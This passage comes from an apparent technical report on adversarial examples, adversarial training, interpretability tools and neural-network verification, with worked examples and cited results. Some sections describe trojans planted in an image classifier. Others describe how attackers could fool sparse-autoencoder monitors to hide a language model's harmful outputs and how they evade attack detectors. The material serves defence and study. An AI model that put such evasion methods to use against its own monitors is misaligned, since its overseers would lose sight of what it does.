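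Nakkiran also devised a task, telling nearly black images from nearly white ones, that has no non-robust features by any reasonable definition. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 such images, about a tenth of them with the wrong label, until it had memorised almost all the labels. A change of 0.01 per pixel was then enough to flip its answer on nearly every test image. The network had been robust after a single pass through the data, before it memorised the wrong labels.

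Some weaknesses are therefore faults in training, and better training could remove them. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accept this in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) and say they never meant to blame the data alone. They claim that a network could still be fragile after its developers had fixed every such fault, because useful non-robust features would remain.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) raises a different objection, that non-robust features which work well for networks trained on labelled examples are hardly usable by networks trained without labels. These features may therefore be closer to shortcuts that suit one way of training than to general facts about dogs and cats. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) presents a rival account, which attributes adversarial examples to the way networks pack many internal features into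 the same units.

### Training against the worst case

If ordinary training encourages a network to use non-robust features, developers can change what training rewards. Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that minimise the average loss L, a measure of how wrong the network's output is:

minimise over θ: average of L(θ, x, y)

Adversarial training minimises the loss after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to each input:

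minimise over θ: average of [maximum over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)]

*Auto-ART* (2026) credits Madry and colleagues with this min-max form. They also defined the standard test for CIFAR-10, in which an attacker can change each colour value by up to 8/255, or about 3% of its full range.

For each batch of examples, the training program first searches for harmful changes to the inputs, then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered inputs. To search, it calculates the slope of the loss at the input, takes a small step in the direction that increases the loss, and repeats this several times, staying within the limit. It has to recalculate the slope at every step because the slope may change when the input crosses a fold. With ten search steps, each adjustment takes about eleven slope calculations instead of one.

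In the photo example, the attacker can always reverse the texture, so a network that relies on texture has a high worst-case loss on every photo. Adversarial training would therefore teach the network to rely on shape.

In a March 2020 note, the CERT Coordination Center called adversarial training the only well-tested defence against attacks of this kind, but said that it only makes attacks significantly harder and doesn't guarantee that a model is safe. One reason is that the search for harmful input changes may miss the worst one. Another is that the training covers only the changes the developer chose to allow. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) says that the main limitations of adversarial training include its failure to protect against other kinds of attack and the difficulty of applying it to large models.

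A limit on the size of each change also makes less sense for files than for photos. Spring and colleagues point out that someone with permission to change a file can usually change it as much as they like. A malware detector that resisted every change of 3% could still fail if an attacker left the original program intact and added a lot of new material.

### The cost in accuracy

In the photo example, switching from texture to shape raises accuracy under attack from zero to 90% but lowers ordinary accuracy from 95% to 90%. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), by Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, reports a similar trade-off in real networks. When the researchers allowed larger changes to the inputs during adversarial training, the networks became less accurate on ordinary inputs. They argue that this may be unavoidable because accuracy and robustness are different goals.

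Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, divide the error under attack into two parts:

error under attack = ordinary error + boundary error

The boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly but that are close enough to its boundary for an allowed change to flip the label. In the photo example, the texture classifier has an ordinary error of 5% and a boundary error of 95%, while the shape classifier has an ordinary error of 10% and no boundary error. Zhang and colleagues used this division to design TRADES, a training method that lets a developer give up some ordinary accuracy to reduce the boundary error.

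The trade-off between accuracy and robustness doesn't apply to every task. Ilyas and colleagues describe a task where a classifier can be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Ordinary training finds an accurate but fragile classifier for it, and adversarial training finds the perfect one.

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, measured the cost on real photographs by comparing 186 robust models with ordinary ones. The robust models come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests them all with the same set of four attacks, AutoAttack. These are the most robust models on three of its benchmarks:

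| Photographs | Largest change per colour value | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet (1,000 categories) | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

On CIFAR-10, the best model misclassifies about 6 of every 100 unaltered photos, and the attacks make it misclassify another 18. The newest model on the leaderboard is from 2024.

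Robust models sacrifice less ordinary accuracy than they used to. On ImageNet, the average ordinary accuracy of new robust models rose from 62.6% in 2019 to 77.4% in 2024, while that of the best ordinary model rose from 87.5% to 91.0%, so the gap shrank from about 25 points to 14. This was probably due mostly to better methods and network designs, since 29 of the 30 robust ImageNet models used no extra training data. On CIFAR-10, the gap shrank from about 12 points to 8, though extra data may have helped, since about a quarter of the robust models used it. One model that combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one came within 4.3 points of the best ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10.

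Part of the gap exists because the best ordinary models use more powerful designs. When Bunzel compared each robust ImageNet model with an ordinary one of the same design, the robust models were on average 8.5 points less accurate, though one was 0.4 points more accurate. This comparison somewhat understates the difference, because many of the figures for ordinary models come from older training recipes that developers have since improved.

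Newer defences still reduce ordinary accuracy. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports a modest loss from its own method and calls this a common trade-off. These results are all for photographs, and the loss for malware detectors could be larger or smaller. But losing even a few percentage points would be serious for a product whose operators set its threshold to flag no more than 1% of clean files.

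### Defences that passed their own tests

Researchers have proposed many other defences, but most of those that others re-examined closely have failed, usually against an adaptive attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines this as an attack designed with full knowledge of the finished defence. The attacker is bound only by the agreed limits on what an attack may do.

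Testing a defence only with existing attacks can be misleading because most of them find harmful changes by following the slope of the model's score. A defence can disrupt this search without removing the harmful changes. If a developer rounds the two-unit network's score to the nearest whole number, the slope becomes zero almost everywhere, so an attack that follows it makes no progress and the network looks robust. But the alarm still sounds for exactly the same inputs, because scores of 0.5 or more round to at least 1. An attacker who knows about the rounding can follow the slope of the original score instead.

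*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* reports that Carlini and Wagner got past ten early methods for detecting adversarial examples. It also reports that seven of nine defences accepted at a major machine learning conference in 2018 relied on disrupting the model's gradients, and that adaptive attacks defeated all seven.

After that, developers began to test their own defences with adaptive attacks, but often not thoroughly enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated thirteen published defences whose developers had attempted such tests. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that researchers have to tailor adaptive attacks to each defence and can't automate them.

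Automated tests still catch many exaggerated results. According to *Auto-ART*, Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 defended models and found many less robust than their developers had reported, some by more than 10 points. The leaderboard figures for accuracy under attack also come from AutoAttack. They are best read as upper limits, because an attack designed for a particular model might reduce its score further.

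### How much of this comes from opacity?

The developers of the thirteen defences had complete access to their own models and still overestimated their robustness, which is good evidence that opacity makes repairs harder to check. They couldn't tell by inspection whether a defence had removed the harmful input changes or only made them harder to find, so they had to rely on attacks, and their attacks were too weak. This mistake is avoidable with the linear classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues used to tell 3s from 7s, because anyone can calculate the worst possible change exactly from its weights.

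The weaknesses themselves seem to come more from the data and the task. The linear classifier failed under attack even though all its weights were visible, and Ilyas and colleagues made a network much more robust by changing only its training photos. But filtering those photos required a network that was already robust, so this method doesn't let developers avoid adversarial training.

Opacity and fragility may also have a common cause. If a network relies on patterns that people can't perceive, any explanation they can understand will leave those patterns out and so won't be faithful to how the network produced its output. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that developers can't make such a network understandable without changing how they train it. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) also treats such non-robust features as useful for prediction, and suggests that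 people may miss them because human eyesight isn't sharp enough or the patterns are spread across the whole image.

If Cylance's engineers had been able to read their whole model, they would have seen how much weight it gave to the game's text and could have reduced it before Skylight noticed. They would probably also have found many other signs of harmless software that an attacker could copy. Most of these signs would help the model recognize harmless programs, so removing them all would cause more false alarms. A monotonic classifier, whose malware score can't fall when someone adds material to a file, would rule out this type of attack. CERT advised security companies to keep using signatures and rules alongside machine learning.

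## Does looking inside the network help?

Feature attributions and surrogate models describe a classifier in terms of its inputs. Cylance's engineers might have used them to learn that text from a video game lowered a file's score, but not what happened inside the network between the text and the score. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study that part by examining the activity of a network's units. They look for internal features, which are patterns of activity that represent a property of the input, and test how the network uses them. If this works, step 1 of the argument no longer holds for every deep network, and engineers gain another way to find the cause of a failure.

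### Probes and interventions

The simplest tool is a linear probe. A researcher runs the network on examples labelled for some property, such as whether a text is in French, and records the activity of one layer. The researcher then fits a weighted sum of that activity to predict the property. If the probe predicts accurately on new examples, the layer contains information about the property.

The network may not use the information a probe reads from it. Suppose we add a third unit, h3 = max(0, x2), to the two-unit network but give it a weight of zero in the score. A probe could read any positive x2 perfectly from h3, yet h3 has no effect on the alarm. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, points out that even networks with random parameters make many properties of their inputs readable, so a probe can detect a property that the trained network ignores.

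An intervention can show whether an internal feature affects the output or is only correlated with it. The researcher changes the feature by hand, lets the rest of the calculation run as usual and checks whether the output changes. Setting h3 to zero doesn't change the output. Setting h2 to zero does change it for the attack at x1 = 1.6, x2 = 0.8, which the network missed with a score of 0.4. The score rises to 2.8 and the alarm sounds, so h2 was keeping it silent. A feature and an output may be correlated because both depend on something else, but here the researcher changed only the feature, so the feature must be responsible.

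Interventions also show how much a feature matters. The survey describes single neurons that detect French text in language models. Switching off such a neuron raised the loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in a model about 100 times larger.

### More features than dimensions

A probe can find only a property that someone has thought to look for. Examining the units one by one often works no better, because a single unit may respond to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives one explanation. A network can represent a property as a direction, a particular mix of activity across many units, and it can fit more directions into a layer than the layer has dimensions. In this arrangement, called superposition, the directions overlap, so the properties they represent interfere with one another.

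For example, suppose a layer of a malware detector has two units and represents three features. Only two directions in a plane can be at right angles, so at least two of the three features must overlap. Say that feature A, "comes from a known software company", has the direction (1, 0), and feature B, "has a settings menu", has the direction (0.6, 0.8). Their overlap is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6. If the third feature is absent, a later layer that measures A gets

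reading of A = strength of A + 0.6 × strength of B

If a program has an ordinary settings menu and comes from an unknown source, A is 0 and B is 1, so A's reading is 0.6 instead of 0. The network can allow for this by ignoring readings of A below 0.7. But if an attacker adds menus to a malicious program until B reaches 1.5, A's reading rises to 0.9, and the detector treats the program as coming from a known company.

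When many features overlap with A, an attacker can change A's reading a lot even if each overlap is tiny. Suppose 100 features each overlap with A by 0.05. An ordinary program might have three of them at full strength, which adds 0.15 to A's reading. An attacker who raises all 100 by 0.2 adds 100 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 1.0, as much as if A were fully present. Small changes added up the same way in the linear classifier, but here the sum is over internal features.

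A sparse autoencoder is a tool for undoing the overlap. It is a small extra network that rewrites a layer's activity as a sum of a few directions from a much longer list:

activity ≈ strength 1 × direction 1 + strength 2 × direction 2 + …

Its training favours accurate sums that use few directions at once, and it requires no labels. People then decide what each direction stands for by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly.

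Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia-70M, a small language model. Each autoencoder approximated a layer's activity as a sum of directions, called features, and had 64 times as many features as the layer had dimensions. People rated the features as much easier to interpret than single neurons, but the sums missed between 1% and 15% of the variation in the activity.

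Marks and colleagues then looked for circuits. A circuit is a set of internal features, with the connections between them, that produces a particular behaviour. To find one, they estimated how much the output would change if they intervened on each feature, and kept the features with large effects. One behaviour was choosing between "is" and "are" to match the subject of a sentence. Circuits with fewer than 100 parts accounted for most of the model's performance on such tasks, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. (The comparison is somewhat unfair to neurons, because some of the parts were bundles of everything an autoencoder had missed in a layer.)

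### Does superposition make networks fragile?

Superposition, in which a network's features overlap, would help explain why networks are both hard to interpret and easy to fool, if attackers exploit that overlap. Elhage and colleagues tested this on toy models, small networks trained to compress a list of features into a narrow layer and then reconstruct it. As superposition formed, the models became more than three times as vulnerable to attacks that could change an input by up to 10% of the average input's size. Elhage and colleagues were hesitant to say how much this explains about real networks.

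*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* tests whether superposition affects robustness and whether robustness affects superposition, using models with 100 features and 20 units. Making each feature rarer in the data increased superposition, and the models generally became easier to attack. Adversarial training made them harder to attack and reduced superposition. The paper also examines ResNet18, a widely used image classifier, where nobody knows the true features or can set the amount of superposition. Sparse autoencoders reproduced the activity of adversarially trained versions more accurately than that of standard versions, which suggests less superposition but doesn't measure it directly.

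In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) predicted attacks on toy classifiers from the overlaps between features. They calculated from the weights which input change would do the most damage, and a standard attack found changes in nearly the same direction (a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is identical). When the narrow layer had as many dimensions as there were categories, the network kept the categories' directions at right angles, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

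The toy classifiers also suggest why attackers can use a substitute model to develop attacks that work on their target. When features in the data were unrelated, separately trained networks arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks on one network worked on another. When strong correlations in the data forced the networks into the same arrangement, 98% of attacks worked on both.

The evidence from real image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks to sort photos into ten categories and measured how well the overlaps predicted which other categories' scores an attack would disturb. The correlation was 0.89 when the layer before the output had two dimensions, but 0.16 when it had ten. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, these networks' robustness to attack stayed low however many dimensions that layer had, so removing the overlap there did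 not protect them.

Superposition can't be the only cause of adversarial examples. The logistic regression model that classified 3s and 7s was easy to fool, even though it has no internal layer in which features could overlap. Stevinson and colleagues conclude only that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, not that it is necessary.

In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) found that adversarial training doesn't always reduce superposition. They used sparse autoencoders to estimate how many features a network represents. Adversarial training raised the estimate up to twofold on tasks with two categories, but cut it by up to 60% on tasks with ten. In a ResNet-18, the estimate fell in the early layers but rose as much as fourfold in the later ones. They suggest that networks become robust by adding features when they have spare capacity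 and by dropping features when they don't. Their method and the ResNet-18 test in the earlier paper both depend on how well a sparse autoencoder recovers the true features, so neither is conclusive.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tries to connect superposition with non-robust features, the useful but easily reversed patterns that Ilyas and colleagues described. He gave a toy model 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, and adversarial training made it drop exactly the weak ones. This result is less surprising than it sounds because the strong features were 30 times as strong as the weak ones, and the attacks were scaled to the size of the whole input, so an attack could be several times as large as any weak feature. Elimadi also chose the range of settings in which adversarial training consistently made models drop more features.

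### Removing a shortcut without new data

Marks and colleagues also used internal features to repair a classifier. They trained one on top of Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender predicted the label perfectly. Their repair method, SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Find the circuit behind the classifier's answers. It contained 67 features.
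2. Look at the texts that activate each feature, and judge whether the feature is relevant to the task. The researchers judged 55 irrelevant, including one that promotes words associated with women.
3. Switch off the irrelevant features.
4. If necessary, retrain the classifier on the same biased data with those features still off.

They tested the result on a balanced set, with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

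| Classifier | Correct profession | Answer matches gender | Correct in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Irrelevant features off | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Features off, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data instead | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

If a classifier ignored gender, its predictions would match gender about half the time. With SHIFT, the classifier came close to that, and after retraining it was as accurate overall as one trained on balanced data. This improves on the repairs to traffic detectors, where engineers had to collect new traffic or delete whole input features. The method would not have worked with single neurons, because the researchers could interpret almost none of them. Even when they used the balanced data to choose 55 neurons to switch off, accuracy reached only 75.5%.

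The test was favourable to the method because Marks and colleagues had themselves built the shortcut into the data, and most people can recognise a feature that responds to "she" or "her". An engineer looking at features of a malware detector might not know which were irrelevant.

Later work extends SHIFT but relaxes some of its conditions. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) reports that SHIFT also improved a biased classifier built on a larger model, Gemma-2-2B, with a language model instead of a person judging the features. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) used more specialised autoencoders and raised accuracy in the worst group from 76.0% to 88.5% without retraining. But it used the balanced data to choose which features to switch off, and SHIFT was designed to work without that data.

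*Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) studied shortcuts that nobody had planted. The researchers split the activity in an image classifier's last internal layer into components, and people labelled the ones that responded to something other than the object. Four classifiers trained on ImageNet assigned photos to the object's category even when the photos contained only the shortcut. Subtracting the component's contribution from the score made a classifier rely much less on the shortcut, and the researchers could transfer the repair to other ImageNet classifiers.

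### Searching for planted flaws

An engineer usually doesn't know what is wrong with a model. To test tools for finding out, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 flaws, called trojans, in an image classifier. Each trojan links a trigger to a wrong answer. For example, a smiley emoji anywhere in a photo made the classifier answer "bullfrog", and a fork sometimes made it answer "cicada". The trojans lowered accuracy on ordinary photos by only 2.9 percentage points. Because the researchers know the triggers, they can check whether a tool leads people to the right one.

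Casper and colleagues first gave 16 attribution methods photos that already contained a trigger. Most struggled to highlight the trigger better than a simple edge detector. Seven other tools, which needed no such photos, gradually built an image that strongly activated a chosen output or internal unit, and a person then looked for a recognisable object in it. These tools did better, though Casper and colleagues saw much room for improvement.

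*The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024), which built on this test, reports that people using the earlier tools had picked the correct trigger from eight options 49% of the time. Guessing would give 12.5%, so the tools clearly helped. But an engineer with a faulty malware detector has no list of eight possible causes. Networks also tend to learn trojans especially strongly, so accidental shortcuts may be harder to find. The competition's organisers call the test a basic sanity check.

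### Sparse autoencoders against simpler tools

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how well sparse autoencoders could help detect harmful intent in users' prompts to a language model. They built the detectors on one set of prompts and tested them on different ones. Sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which need little compute. Partly because of this result, the team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

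This is evidence against one internal tool but in favour of another, since a linear probe also uses a network's internal activity. The probe doesn't help people understand the network much, though, because it computes a weighted sum of units they can't interpret individually. An engineer whose probe missed a harmful prompt would again have trouble finding out why.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* compared the same two kinds of tool on many datasets. Sparse autoencoders sometimes did better on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of simpler methods brought no consistent gain. They also seemed promising for finding shortcuts and poor-quality data until the researchers got similar results with simple methods. This is a more serious problem for troubleshooting than the DeepMind result, because finding unexpected patterns is supposed to be a strength of sparse autoencoders.

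The interpretability company Goodfire argues in *Rakuten SAE Probes for PII Detection* that such comparisons may undervalue sparse autoencoders because they mostly use clean labels and data similar to the training data. This is a reasonable objection to some of the tests, but it doesn't rebut the DeepMind result, since that test used shifted data on purpose.

### Can an attacker fool the tools too?

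A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network with thresholds, so a small change to the input can switch one of its features on or off. In the settings menu example, the interference that misled the detector could also make an analyst's tool show "known software company". *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) warns that attackers could use such changes to hide a language model's harmful outputs from the people monitoring it. The paper proposes tests in which an attacker tries to change the features the tool detects, or to make them match those of an unrelated text. It calls this kind of robustness important but little studied.

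Attacks on the classifier change what the autoencoder detects. In the ResNet18 experiments, ordinary images activated an average of 126 autoencoder features in the last layer tested, while strongly attacked images activated 351. A defender might use that increase to spot attacks, but an attacker who knew about the check could try to fool the classifier while keeping the count low. Attackers have already got past earlier methods for detecting adversarial examples.

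Accidental changes in the input can also make internal tools fail. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, notes that an internal direction used to reduce toxic language may stop working on new slang or in another language. A monitor based on internal features may then miss a dangerous input without any sign of failure. The review recommends combining internal tools with safeguards that check behaviour, and testing the tools on inputs designed to make them fail.

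Interventions can mislead too. To test a circuit, researchers usually replace the signals from the rest of the network, so the circuit no longer operates under normal conditions. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared circuits that four standard methods had found in language models. A common score ranked the worse-behaving circuit higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. Restoring some of the intact network's signals corrected 96 of the 100 persistent errors that the researchers tested. The traffic classifiers had a similar problem, since altering a header field also made the input unfamiliar.

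*Certified Circuits* (2026) offers a partial remedy. Its method keeps only those parts of a circuit that would still be included if the set of example images changed somewhat. In a circuit for watches, it kept units that respond to dials and mostly dropped units that respond to hands and wrists. On two collections of unusual photos, the full classifier's accuracy fell to 20% and 7%, while the circuits scored 93% and 94%. These scores may overstate the circuits' advantage. If each circuit is specific to one category, a circuit for watches could do well on photos of watches partly by favouring that answer, whereas the full classifier has to choose among many categories.

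### What supporters and sceptics disagree about

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that researchers could analyze a network's internals to diagnose and repair known failures, detect faulty reasoning behind correct answers, and anticipate new failures. According to the paper, this requires claims that others can reproduce and that make falsifiable predictions.

SHIFT and the ImageNet repairs are good evidence that looking inside a network helps with diagnosis and repair. Anticipating failures is the use that matters most for step 2 of the argument. The best evidence for this use comes from Stevinson and colleagues, who calculated the most damaging input change in advance for toy classifiers. Those networks were simple enough to analyse completely, and the prediction became much less accurate in image classifiers with less overlap.

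Sceptics can cite Casper and colleagues, who observed in 2023 that interpretability tools had identified comparatively few previously unknown faults. Simple methods have since matched sparse autoencoders at finding shortcuts. Autoencoders also miss part of a network's activity, which is a particular worry in security because an attacker can look for weaknesses there too.

Even the successful repairs depended on ordinary testing. Marks and colleagues needed a balanced set of biographies to show that SHIFT had worked, because a classifier that relied entirely on gender would have scored perfectly on the biased training data.

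## Can testing or mathematical proof replace understanding?

If even a repair like SHIFT has to be checked with an ordinary test, an operator might test a classifier's behaviour directly, without looking inside the model. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) take this view of neural networks in *Reluplex*. They accept step 1 of the argument, writing that the structure of large networks makes them incomprehensible to humans, and conclude that people need programs that automatically prove facts about networks. If this works, step 4 no longer follows, because an operator could measure the risk of relying on a model that nobody understands.

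### What a clean test record can show

Nobody can test every input, so testers have to rely on a sample. Magika reads 1,536 bytes of each file, and each byte has 256 possible values, which makes about 10^3,699 possible inputs. There are about 10^63 ways to change just 13 bytes of a single file.

Suppose a classifier fails on a share p of inputs. The chance that it passes n random tests without a failure is (1 − p)^n. If this chance is below 5%, a clean record lets us reject that value of p with 95% confidence. The largest value we can't reject satisfies

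(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate is probably no more than 1 in 1,000. The same calculation works for a spam filter with three weights and a network with a billion, so testers don't need to understand the model to make this estimate.

Error bounds based on testing require independent tests, drawn from the same population of inputs that the classifier will receive in use, and a reliable way to recognise a wrong answer. For example, more campus tests of the password-guessing detectors would have tightened the bound for the campus but would not have revealed how badly the detectors performed in the cloud.

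The bound can still be useful when failures are accidental. Katz and colleagues studied networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Earlier certification work on the system included 1.5 million simulated encounters. If a network passed them all, and they resembled real encounters, its failure rate would be at most about 2 per million. Katz and colleagues correctly object that this doesn't prove there are no faults between the tested points, but other aircraft aren't flown to trigger those faults.

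Random testing can miss rare failures that an attacker can find. Suppose one in a million altered versions of a malicious file gets past a detector. A tester who tries 3,000 random alterations has a 99.7% chance of finding none of them, while an attacker who follows the slope of the detector's score may need only a few dozen steps to find one.

Results from VNN-COMP, an annual competition for programs that prove or refute claims about networks, show that the search method matters a lot. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,080 claims about small text classifiers. Each claim was that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in a certain region, and 662 of them were false. SobolBox, a tool that treats the network as a black box and starts from points spread evenly over the region, found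 a wrong answer in 203 cases. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that follows the slope, found one in all 662. The 20-second limit may have held SobolBox back, but these classifiers had only 30 inputs, and sampling covers a region less well as the number of inputs grows.

### Proving that no small change matters

A proof can cover every input in a region, including the ones an attacker would look for. The usual claim is local robustness. A classifier f is locally robust at an input x, with radius ε, if

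f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ such that |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every feature i

A verifier is a program that searches for either a proof of this claim or a counterexample, which is an allowed x′ that f puts in a different category. The claim covers the neighbourhood of one input, so the operator has to check it again for each new input. It also requires only that the category stay the same, so a classifier can satisfy it and still give the wrong category.

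A ReLU network is linear within each on/off pattern of its units, so a verifier could in principle check the patterns one by one, but n units allow up to 2^n patterns. Katz and colleagues proved that this verification problem is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is quick to check, but a method that always found one quickly would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method, so there is probably no shortcut that always works.

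Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the solver has to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, one ReLU can check a clause:

clause = 1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + (1 − c)))

The result is 1 if at least one part of the clause is true and 0 otherwise. The network then adds up these results, and the total equals the number of clauses only if every clause is true. (Extra units keep the inputs very close to 0 or 1.) Deciding whether the output can reach that total therefore solves the puzzle.

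This result is about the worst case. In their experiments, Katz and colleagues often found that after their program had tried both states of about 10% of the units, it could work out the states of the rest.

### Bounds by hand

Verifiers avoid most of the cases by calculating bounds. In the two-unit network, h1 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1), h2 = max(0, x1 − x2), and the alarm sounds when 2 × h1 − 3 × h2 is at least 0.5. At x1 = 1.0 and x2 = 0.9, the score is 1.5. To find out whether someone who can change each input by up to 0.15 could silence the alarm, we can pass ranges through the network instead of single numbers:

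1. x1 is between 0.85 and 1.15, and x2 is between 0.75 and 1.05.
2. x1 + x2 − 1 is between 0.6 and 1.2, and so is h1.
3. x1 − x2 is between −0.2 and 0.4, so h2 is between 0 and 0.4.
4. The score is at least 2 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = 0 and at most 2 × 1.2 − 0 = 2.4.

The lower bound of 0 is below the threshold, so this calculation proves nothing, although the score never actually falls below 0.6 in this region. The bound is loose because step 4 combines the lowest h1, which requires x1 = 0.85, with the highest h2, which requires x1 = 1.15, and no single input can have both values of x1. In a deep network, each layer adds more errors of this kind.

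We can fix this by splitting the problem into two cases and keeping the formulas. Step 2 shows that h1 is on throughout the region, so only h2 is undecided. If h2 is off, the score is 2 × h1, which is at least 1.2. If h2 is on, the score is −x1 + 5x2 − 2, which is at least −1.15 + 3.75 − 2 = 0.6. Both are above 0.5, so the alarm sounds throughout the region. We proved this without knowing what h1 or h2 stands for, which is what supporters of verification have in mind.

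The best verifiers combine these two ideas and run many cases at once on graphics processors. Each undecided unit can still double the number of cases, so the verifiers sometimes run out of time.

### What verifiers can handle

Verifiers have become much faster. In 2017, Katz and colleagues tried to prove one property of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, concerning the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. They succeeded for 41 networks in about four and a half days in total, and ran out of time on the other four. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 claims about these networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per claim.

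The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 claims in the main part of the competition. Its results varied a lot with the type of network:

| Networks | Claims | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Malware classifiers | 150 | 121 | 29 | 0 |
| VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
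| Traffic sign classifiers with two-valued weights | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Image classifiers, with claims chosen for difficulty | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |

The malware result is encouraging for security. *Case Study* (2024) presented formal verification of malware classifiers as new, and two years later a verifier settled every such claim in the competition. But the claims were fairly easy, since SuperSimple settled 149 of them. The VGG16 result is also less general than the network's size suggests, because some of those claims allowed changes to only a single pixel. The transformers, which use the same attention mechanism as language models, had two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters.

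Verifying only part of a system can also leave out the part most likely to fail. In the text classifier benchmark, a language model converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network classifies the list. The verifier checks only the small network, for inputs inside a box drawn around the numbers for known rewordings of a sentence. A new rewording may fall outside the box, and a counterexample inside it may not correspond to any sentence.

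Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes the networks much less accurate. For one of the 2026 benchmarks, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University used state-of-the-art methods to train classifiers on CIFAR-10. The better of two networks had an ordinary accuracy of 57.19%. Its certified accuracy, the share of test photos it classified correctly and for which a verifier proved that no change of up to 8/255 per colour value would alter the answer, was 35.49%. Both figures are far below those of the best RobustBench model. But RobustBench's accuracy under attack is an upper limit on true robustness, while certified accuracy is a lower limit, so the gap between them partly reflects what verifiers can't yet prove.

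An operator who chooses a network by certified accuracy might pick one that is easier to check but not more robust. Of two networks trained for changes of up to 2/255, the wider one had better ordinary accuracy (85.37% against 83.54%) but lower certified accuracy (60.28% against 66.04%). However, the verifier ran out of time on 14.33% of the photos for the wider network and 6.58% for the other, so the wider one may be the more robust of the two.

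Verifiers are programs too, and they have bugs. Ladner and colleagues recorded 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from α,β-CROWN. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200 transformer claims, far more than any rival, and received full marks because nobody produced a counterexample. But the benchmark's designers had removed photos for which an attack had already succeeded, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose a faulty verifier. The organisers hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check.

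Rounding causes a subtler problem, because many verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, while computers round numbers. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, found counterexamples that made a network fail on some hardware but not on other hardware. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) provides 912 pieces of network code with known answers for testing tools that verify the code itself.

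### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing works on much larger models because it never looks inside them. The developer starts with any classifier, adds random noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the most common category has probability pA and the runner-up has probability pB, no change smaller than R can alter the smoothed answer:

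R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, it gives 1.28 and −1.28, so with σ = 0.5, R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

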